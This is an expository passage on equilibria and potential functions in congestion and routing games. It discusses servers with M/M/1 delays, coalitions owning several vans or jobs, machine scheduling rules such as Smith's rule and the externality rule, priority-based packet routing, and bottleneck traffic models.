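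Ewerhart has a test for potentials that only need to move in the right direction with every improving move. If a game has such a potential, then at any equilibrium where no player is at the edge of her range and the cross-derivatives aren't zero, we can multiply each player's cross-derivatives by a positive weight of her own to make them equal for every pair of players. Clients who share two servers pass this test. Each client's cross-derivative is the same whichever other client we compare her with, so we can use its reciprocal as her weight. The test therefore can't rule out such a potential, but passing it doesn't prove that one exists.

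### Several clients with the maximum objective

With the maximum objective, each client uses only the servers with the lowest mean delay in her reach. The loads that meet this condition minimise the sum of the integrals of the delay functions,

$$\sum_j \int_0^{\ell_j} T_j(z)\,dz = \sum_j \ln \frac{\mu_j}{\mu_j - \ell_j} .$$

When waiting times equal loads, this is half the sum of squared loads. The earlier argument still applies because the sum is convex whenever delays rise with load, so an equilibrium exists and all equilibria have the same loads.

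For M/M/1 queues, this sum is smallest when the product of the servers' spare capacities is largest. In the example with 3 jobs, the product is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 with equal delays and 1.757 × 1.243 = 2.18 when one client minimises her total.

As with squared loads, some improving moves raise the sum, but a client who moves to her best division always lowers it. If clients take turns moving to their best divisions, starting with no server overloaded, they minimise a convex function one client at a time. Each client has only one best division, so the loads approach their equilibrium values for any number of clients and servers.

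### Taking turns with the total objective

With the total objective, there is no comparable general proof that clients reach an equilibrium by taking turns. Orda and colleagues proved that they do when there are two clients and two links. If one client sends more over a link, the other's best reply is to send the same or less there. The flows therefore keep moving in one direction until they reach the equilibrium.

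Suppose the client of weight 1 starts by sending all her flow to the fast server. The client of weight 2 responds by sending 1.348 there, and the smaller client then reduces her flow to that server from 1 to 0.900. After each takes another turn, the larger client sends 1.417 and the smaller one sends 0.859. With further turns, these flows converge to 1.465 and 0.831.

With two servers, the argument extends to any number of clients. Let $h_i(x)$ be the amount that the others would have to send to server A to make $x$ client $i$'s best choice, and define

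$$V = \sum_{i<k} x_i x_k - \sum_i \int_0^{x_i} h_i(z)\,dz .$$

When client $i$ increases $x_i$, $V$ changes at a rate equal to the others' load at A minus $h_i(x_i)$. This is negative below her best reply and positive above it, so $V$ is lowest when she plays her best reply. An extra unit from her also affects her marginal costs more than an extra unit from someone else, which makes $V$ strictly convex. Clients who take turns making best replies therefore approach its only minimum, which is the equilibrium. (This is a calculation from the model. Brun and colleagues listed the case of two links and any number of players as future work in 2022.)

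This method fails for three or more servers because a single number no longer describes what the other clients do. For two clients, Mertzios (2009), in *Fast Convergence of Routing Games with Splittable Flows*, measured how much flow moves at each turn. On networks built by joining links side by side or end to end, including any number of parallel links, this amount shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each turn. With straight-line delays, it at least halves. The guaranteed reduction is smaller if delays rise much more steeply at some loads than at others, as they do near a server's capacity. In the example with clients of weight 2 and 1, each move is still 60% to 70% as large as the one before.

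Brun, Prabhu and Seregina (2014), in *On the convergence of the best-response algorithm in routing games*, asked whether a small difference between two starting points must fade after many rounds of best replies. They proved that it must fade for two clients with a wide class of delay functions, and for any number of clients with linear delays. They conjectured that the same holds for any number of clients and parallel links under reasonable convexity assumptions. In 2022, Brun and colleagues still presented this as a conjecture, supported by numerical experiments.

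The 2026 convergence result by Harks concerns a different process, in which all clients gradually shift demand at the same time instead of taking turns. For $n$ clients and M/M/1 queues, its limit on how sharply delays may curve works out as

$$\frac{\ell}{\mu} \le \frac{n+1}{2n}$$

at every load that can occur. Two clients may therefore use up to 75% of a server's capacity and three clients up to two thirds, while the limit approaches one half for large numbers. If clients could overload a server by all using it at once, as in the examples here, the guarantee doesn't apply.

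Harks also studied a version that adds a small penalty for concentrating demand on a few links. On parallel links, if every client uses every link at a resting point of this process, clients who start close enough to it return to it, even when delays curve more sharply. In more general games, a resting point can be unstable, as in Harks's example with three clients whose delays are polynomials of degree six.

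### Facilities that choose locations

The contrast between the objectives in the two-stage game remains with M/M/1 queues. One example is the path of four vertices with clients of weight 3, 2, 7 and 1, where each of the two facilities can serve 10 jobs per unit of time. At this capacity, no placement overloads a facility that is the only one some client can reach.

Under the maximum objective, equal delays at identical servers mean equal loads, so the loads are the same as before. The placements $(v_2, v_4)$ and $(v_3, v_4)$ are still equilibria.

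When the facilities are at $(v_3, v_4)$, the client of weight 7 can reach both, and the other clients leave capacities of 8 at $v_3$ and 9 at $v_4$. Under the total objective, the square-root rule gives loads of about 5.15 at $v_3$ and 4.85 at $v_4$, compared with 5.25 and 4.75 when waiting times equal loads. When the facilities are at $(v_2, v_3)$, the client of weight 2 still sends everything to $v_2$, because her marginal cost is 0.28 at $v_2$ and at least 0.33 at $v_3$. The facilities therefore move through the same cycle.

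| Move | Mover's load |
|---|---|
| $v_2$ to $v_3$, with the other facility at $v_4$ | 5 → 5.15 |
| $v_4$ to $v_2$, with the other facility at $v_3$ | 4.85 → 5 |
| $v_3$ to $v_4$, with the other facility at $v_2$ | 7 → 8 |

The best replies to all four vertices are the same as before, so this instance has no equilibrium either. This too is a calculation from the model, not a published result. With the maximum objective, an equilibrium exists on every network where each facility is fast enough to serve all the demand it could attract. The lemma about facilities that lose load holds whenever waiting times rise continuously with load, so the sorted list of delays still rises with every improving move.

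## Players who own several jobs, vehicles or packets

A delivery company can send its vans down different roads, but it can't split one van between two roads. A firm with several computing jobs and a sender with many data packets have the same kind of choice, since each owns several indivisible units. A player with the maximum objective wants to minimize the time at which her last unit finishes, while a player with the total objective wants to minimize the sum of all her units' times.

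### Merging players

*Equilibrium and Potential in Coalitional Congestion Games* (Kuniavsky and Smorodinsky, 2011) studies coalitions, which are groups of players who act as one and minimise the sum of their costs. Rosenthal's potential guarantees an equilibrium when players have equal weights and act separately, but the game may have no equilibrium once some of them merge into a coalition.

In one example, four vans can each use either of two identical roads. A van's delay is 0, 12, 16 or 18 when one, two, three or four vans use its road. If every van has a different owner, two vans on each road is an equilibrium. In a second version, one company owns three of the vans and a rival owns the fourth.

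| Company's vans on the rival's road | Company's vans on the other road | Company's total | Company's longest delay | Rival's delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 48 | 16 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 36 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 1 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 0 | 54 | 18 | 18 |

When the company minimizes its total delay, it puts two vans on the rival's road, leaving the other road to its third van. The rival then switches roads and reduces its delay from 16 to 12. The company rearranges its vans to bring its total back to 32, the rival switches again, and the cycle repeats forever.

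With the maximum objective, the company prefers the second row, where none of its vans is delayed by more than 12. The rival also stays, because its delay on the other road would be 16, so the outcome is an equilibrium.

The company gains from an uneven split of vans here because the third van on a road adds only 4 to the delay, whereas the second adds 12. The company's total delay is lower with three vans on one road and one on the other than with two on each only if the third van adds less than half as much delay as the second. This can't happen when delays rise in a straight line or curve upwards. Kuniavsky and Smorodinsky credit Ara Hayrapetyan and colleagues with proving that an equilibrium always exists for such delays if each unit uses one resource.

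An equilibrium also always exists when coalitions have at most two members and each member uses one resource, whatever the shape of the delays. If a coalition's members are all on different resources, none of them can relieve another by moving, so the coalition can gain only from moves that would already help a single member. Kuniavsky and Smorodinsky start with an equilibrium in which all members play separately, then rearrange it so that members of the same coalition share resources as little as possible. If some of them still have to share the most crowded resource, reaching an equilibrium may take further moves.

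Merging two players can destroy an equilibrium if each unit needs several resources. Suppose there are three units and three resources, and each unit needs any two of the resources. The waiting time at a resource is 0, 3 or 4 for each user when it has one, two or three users, respectively. One player owns two of the units, and another owns the third. When every resource has two users, each unit has a waiting time of 6. The owner of two units can change the loads to three, two and one, so that her units have waiting times of 7 and 4. Her total falls from 12 to 11, but the other player then moves to make the loads even again. If she instead minimised the longest waiting time among her units, she would keep the even loads, because 6 is less than 7.

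These examples depend on adding up the members' costs. *On Singleton Congestion Games with Resilience Against Collusion* (2020) lets a coalition deviate only if at least one member gains and none loses. Under that rule, the company's vans in the four-van example would stay at delays of 12 each, because switching to delays of 16, 16 and 0 would make two of them worse off. For identical resources with increasing costs, the paper proves that there is always an outcome that withstands deviations by single players, by the given coalitions and by all players together.

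### Potentials for owners

When each owner minimizes the longest delay among her units, an equilibrium still exists after players are merged, provided that each unit uses one resource and delays never fall as load grows. The proof for bottleneck congestion games carries over because an owner's move can lengthen others' delays only on resources she uses after the move. Every improving move therefore lexicographically lowers the list of owners' longest delays, sorted from highest to lowest.

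Fotakis, Kontogiannis and Spirakis (2008), in *Atomic congestion games among coalitions*, proved that coalitions on parallel links have a potential, even if the load a unit adds depends on which link it uses. If waiting times equal loads, we can write down a potential for either objective. The sorted list works for the maximum objective. For the total objective, with each unit's delay multiplied by the load it adds, we can use the exact potential $\Phi$ for divisible clients, with $\sigma_{ij}$ as the combined load of owner $i$'s units on link $j$. The algebra does not depend on the owner being able to split a unit.

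Kuniavsky and Smorodinsky credit Fotakis and colleagues with proving that games among coalitions have a potential whenever costs are straight lines, even when members use several resources. Kuniavsky and Smorodinsky themselves proved a converse for games in which each member uses one resource. If at least one coalition has two members and at least one player acts alone, the game has an exact potential only if all costs are straight lines.

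To see why, suppose that one owner has two vans and a rival has one, and that all three start on road A. The owner moves a van to B, the rival moves to B, the owner's van returns to A, and finally the rival returns. Let $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ be the delays on A with one, two and three vans. The changes in the movers' costs add up to

$$2a_2 - a_1 - a_3 ,$$

since the delays on B cancel out. An exact potential requires this sum to be zero, so the third van must add as much delay as the second. With delays of 0, 12 and 16, the sum is 8. An equilibrium still exists in that case, because no coalition has more than two members.

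### Jobs on shared machines

When the units are jobs on machines, each machine has a rule that determines when jobs finish, and this rule can matter as much as the owners' objective. In *Coordinating Oligopolistic Players in Unrelated Machine Scheduling*, Abed and Huang mention that an owner might minimise either her last finishing time or the sum of her finishing times. They study only the sum, reasoning that an owner would want to move a job that could finish sooner elsewhere, even if her last job still finished at the same time.

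Under one rule, a machine releases all its jobs together when it finishes the last one, so each job's finishing time equals the machine's load. Abed and Huang give an example with two identical machines, where player 1 owns a job of size 1 and player 2 owns jobs of size 2, 1 and 0.1.

| Player 2's jobs with player 1's job | Player 2's other jobs | Player 2's sum | Player 2's last | Player 1's finishing time |
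|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 and 0.1 | 3 + 1.1 + 1.1 = 5.2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 and 0.1 | 2 | 2.1 + 2.1 + 2 = 6.2 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

Player 2 always chooses the first row to minimise her sum, since every other division gives her at least 6.2. Player 1 then moves to the other machine, which leads to the second row, and player 2 rearranges her jobs again, so there is no equilibrium. If player 2 minimises her last finishing time instead, the second row is an equilibrium. When all owners minimise their last finishing times, the sorted list of those times can be used to prove that an equilibrium exists for any number of owners, jobs and machines.

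The sum causes instability because it counts the job of size 0.1 as much as the job of size 2. If player 2 multiplied each finishing time by the job's size, her total would be 7.21 in the first row and 6.31 in the second, and the second row would be an equilibrium. This weighted total is the one to which the exact potential $\Phi$ applies.

The maximum objective gives no such guarantee if machines process the shortest job first. In another example from Abed and Huang, player 1 owns jobs of size 1 and 3, player 2 owns jobs of size 2 and 4, and there are two identical machines.

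| Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Player 1's sum | Player 1's last | Player 2's sum | Player 2's last | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 4 | 3 | 10 | 7 | Player 2 swaps her jobs |
| 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 5 | Player 1 swaps her jobs |

After these two moves, the groups of jobs are the same as in the first row, but on opposite machines. Two more swaps bring every job back to where it started. Each swap lowers both the mover's sum and her last finishing time. In every other outcome, some player can improve under either objective, so the game has no equilibrium under either one. (Abed and Huang state this for the sum. The result for the last finishing time is a calculation from their example.)

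The proof for the maximum objective fails because jobs on the same machine now finish at different times, so a player who moves can leave someone else much worse off than herself. For example, when player 1 swaps her jobs, her last finishing time falls from 5 to 3, but her job of size 3 goes ahead of player 2's job of size 4, which then doesn't finish until 7.

### A rule that makes owners pay for delays

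Abed, Correa and Huang, in *Optimal Coordination Mechanisms for Multi-Job Scheduling Games*, studied owners who minimise a weighted sum of their jobs' finishing times, not owners who care only about their last job. A job's weight $w_j$ measures how much its delay matters. Under Smith's rule, machines process jobs in increasing order of processing time divided by weight. If all weights are equal, the shortest job goes first, so the example with jobs of size 1 to 4 has no equilibrium under Smith's rule either.

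Abed and colleagues restore an equilibrium with what they call the externality rule. Machines still process jobs in the order given by Smith's rule, but hold back each finished job for a time that reflects the delay it has caused other owners. Suppose job $j$ has processing time $p_j$ and goes before job $k$ on the same machine. It delays $k$ by $p_j$, which adds $w_k p_j$ to the total weighted completion time of $k$'s owner. If the jobs have different owners, the machine holds back $j$ just long enough to add the same amount to the total for $j$'s owner.

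This gives the game an exact potential, which we can read off from the costs:

$$\sum_j w_j p_j + \sum_{j \text{ before } k} w_k p_j ,$$

where the second sum covers all pairs of jobs on the same machine. An owner pays each term that involves one of her jobs exactly once, and the remaining terms don't change when she moves her jobs. The potential is therefore also the combined weighted finishing time that Smith's rule would give if machines released jobs immediately.

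In the example, the potential is 14 when the jobs are grouped as {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and 13 when they are grouped as {1, 4} and {2, 3}. In the second grouping, player 1 no longer wants to swap her jobs, because that would raise her cost from 7 to 8. Her job of size 3 would still finish processing earlier, but the machine would hold it back because it delays player 2's job of size 4. No other move helps either player, so the second grouping is an equilibrium.

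Finding an owner's best reply can be NP-complete, so Abed and colleagues mostly use a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which no owner can gain by moving just one job. Under the shortest-first rule, the grouping {1, 2} and {3, 4} is stable in this sense, since player 2 can gain only by moving both jobs at once. But some other games under Smith's rule do not have even a weak equilibrium without randomisation.

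The externality rule also lowers the upper bound on the combined weighted finishing time at a weak equilibrium, from 4 times the minimum under Smith's rule to about 2.618 times. No rule can guarantee a lower factor if it must release all jobs by the time their machine could have processed them.

Dividing a machine's time equally among its unfinished jobs is another way to get a potential, besides holding jobs back. Any two jobs then delay each other by the size of the smaller one. Because these delays are symmetric, the game has an exact potential when each owner minimises the sum of their jobs' finishing times. Abed and Huang also note that the game has a potential.

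### Settling owners in order of priority

Suppose every machine processes all of player 1's jobs first, then all of player 2's, and so on. Player 1 can choose her best division without considering anyone else. Each later player can then choose hers in turn, given the choices already made. Nobody wants to change her choice afterwards, because the players who chose later can't delay her.

This argument works whether the players minimise their last finishing time, the sum of their finishing times or anything else, and different players may have different objectives. It also gives a lexicographic potential, the list of the players' costs, which this time must be ordered by priority rather than by cost. When a player makes an improving move, her own entry falls and those before it don't change, so the list decreases lexicographically even if later entries rise.

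In the example with four jobs, suppose player 1 has priority and puts her jobs of size 1 and 3 on different machines. Player 2 can put her job of size 2 behind the job of size 3, and her job of size 4 behind the job of size 1. Both of her jobs then finish at time 5. She can't lower either her last finishing time or the sum of her finishing times, which is 10, so the outcome is an equilibrium under both objectives.

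The shortest-first rule also processes these jobs in a fixed order, but the order alternates between the two players. Player 2's job of size 2 can delay player 1's job of size 3, which can delay player 2's job of size 4. We therefore can't settle either player's choices first. If each job had a different owner, we could settle the jobs' choices from shortest to longest.

Abed and Huang use an order of players in three rules they designed for machines that may process the same job at different speeds. Under one of them, a job finishes at

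$$C\,\phi^{1/q}\,(L + p) ,$$

where $L$ is the load that players with higher priority have put on the machine, $p$ is the job's own processing time there, and $\phi$ is that time divided by its processing time on its fastest machine. $C$ is the largest number of jobs that anyone owns, and the designer chooses $q > 0$. The factor $C$ leaves the machine enough time to process an owner's jobs even if she sends them all there.

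A job's finishing time under this rule doesn't depend on where its owner sends her other jobs. Her best choice is therefore easy to compute: sending each job to the machine where it would finish soonest minimises both the sum of her finishing times and the latest of them. Under another of the three rules, an owner's jobs delay each other, and finding her best choice is NP-hard. Settling players in order proves that an equilibrium exists there too, but doesn't give a fast way to find one.

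The table compares the machine rules. "Sum only" means that the work on the rule studies owners who minimise a sum.

| Machine rule | Equilibrium when owners minimise their sum | Equilibrium when owners minimise their last finishing time | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release all jobs together | Not always | Always | Sorted list, for the last finishing time |
| Shortest job first | Not always | Not always | None in general |
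| Equal shares of machine time | Always | Sum only | Exact, for the sum |
| Externality rule | Always, with weights | Sum only | Exact, for the weighted sum |
| Fixed order of players | Always | Always | List of costs in priority order |

### Packets with priorities

The same argument applies when each player sends many packets through a network. In *Oligopolistic Competitive Packet Routing* (Peis, Tauer and colleagues, 2018), every link has a travel time and a limit on how many packets can enter it at once. If too many packets reach a link together, they enter according to a publicly known priority order of the players. Peis and colleagues prove that a pure equilibrium always exists, and construct one by computing an earliest arrival flow for each player in turn.

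An earliest arrival flow maximises the number of packets that have reached their destination by each time step. It therefore minimises the last arrival time. It also minimises the sum of arrival times, because that sum equals the number of packets still on their way at each step, added up over all steps.

For example, suppose there are two routes that take 1 and 2 minutes, and each lets in one packet per minute. Player 1 has priority and sends three packets. She sends one along each route immediately and another along the short route a minute later, so they arrive after 1, 2 and 2 minutes. Player 2 then sends one packet along the long route after a minute and another along the short route after two, so both arrive after 3 minutes. Neither player could make her last packet arrive earlier, or reduce the sum of her packets' arrival times, by choosing differently.

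The order of players affects how well the network performs. In *Competitive Packet Routing with Priority Lists*, Harks, Peis and colleagues (2018) proved that finding the best priority list is APX-hard even when the network is a tree, so there is probably no polynomial-time algorithm that gets arbitrarily close to the best list.

### Fleets at a road bottleneck

Players can't be settled in this way if their choices determine who goes first. *Equilibrium Arrival Times to Queues* (Breinbjerg and Østerdal, 2017) studies customers who choose when to join a queue. The queue serves the latest arrival first, interrupting anyone already being served. If all customers planned to arrive at the same moment, one could arrive just afterwards and go ahead of the rest. In the only equilibrium where all customers use the same strategy, each picks an arrival time at random from an interval that starts when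 the queue opens.

On a road, drivers usually get ahead of others by leaving earlier. In a model that William Vickrey published in 1969, vehicles pass through a bottleneck of fixed capacity in the order they reach it. Each has a preferred arrival time, and a trip is worse if the vehicle has to queue or arrives too early or too late. The owner of a fleet also has to consider how her vehicles delay each other.

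*On the Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium in the Bottleneck Model with Atomic Users* (Silva, Lindsey and colleagues, 2017) studies several owners who simultaneously choose departure schedules for their fleets. Each owner considers the congestion costs that her vehicles impose on the rest of her fleet. A pure equilibrium may not exist, and if one does, identical owners may have quite different costs. There can also be several equilibria without queues, in which vehicles start leaving earlier or later than would be best for everyone together. These results concern the costs of whole fleets, so they don't settle what happens if owners care only about their worst-off vehicle.

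In *Equilibrium in a dynamic model of congestion with large and small users*, Lindsey, de Palma and Silva (2019) found that the earlier non-existence result for identical large owners relies on every vehicle in a fleet having the same preferred arrival time. If those times differ enough, a pure equilibrium can exist in which a large owner's vehicles travel while there is a queue.

Whether an equilibrium exists also depends on the type of congestion. Airlines sharing a busy airport face a similar scheduling problem, and Verhoef and Silva (2015), in *Dynamic Equilibrium at a Congestible Facility under Market Power*, note that earlier work using a bottleneck model found no pure equilibrium among competing airlines. They replaced the bottleneck with flow congestion, where a trip's delay depends on the rate of traffic at its own time instead of on a queue left by earlier vehicles. In the published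 version, Verhoef and Silva (2017) report that a unique and stable pure equilibrium then always exists, even where the bottleneck model has none.
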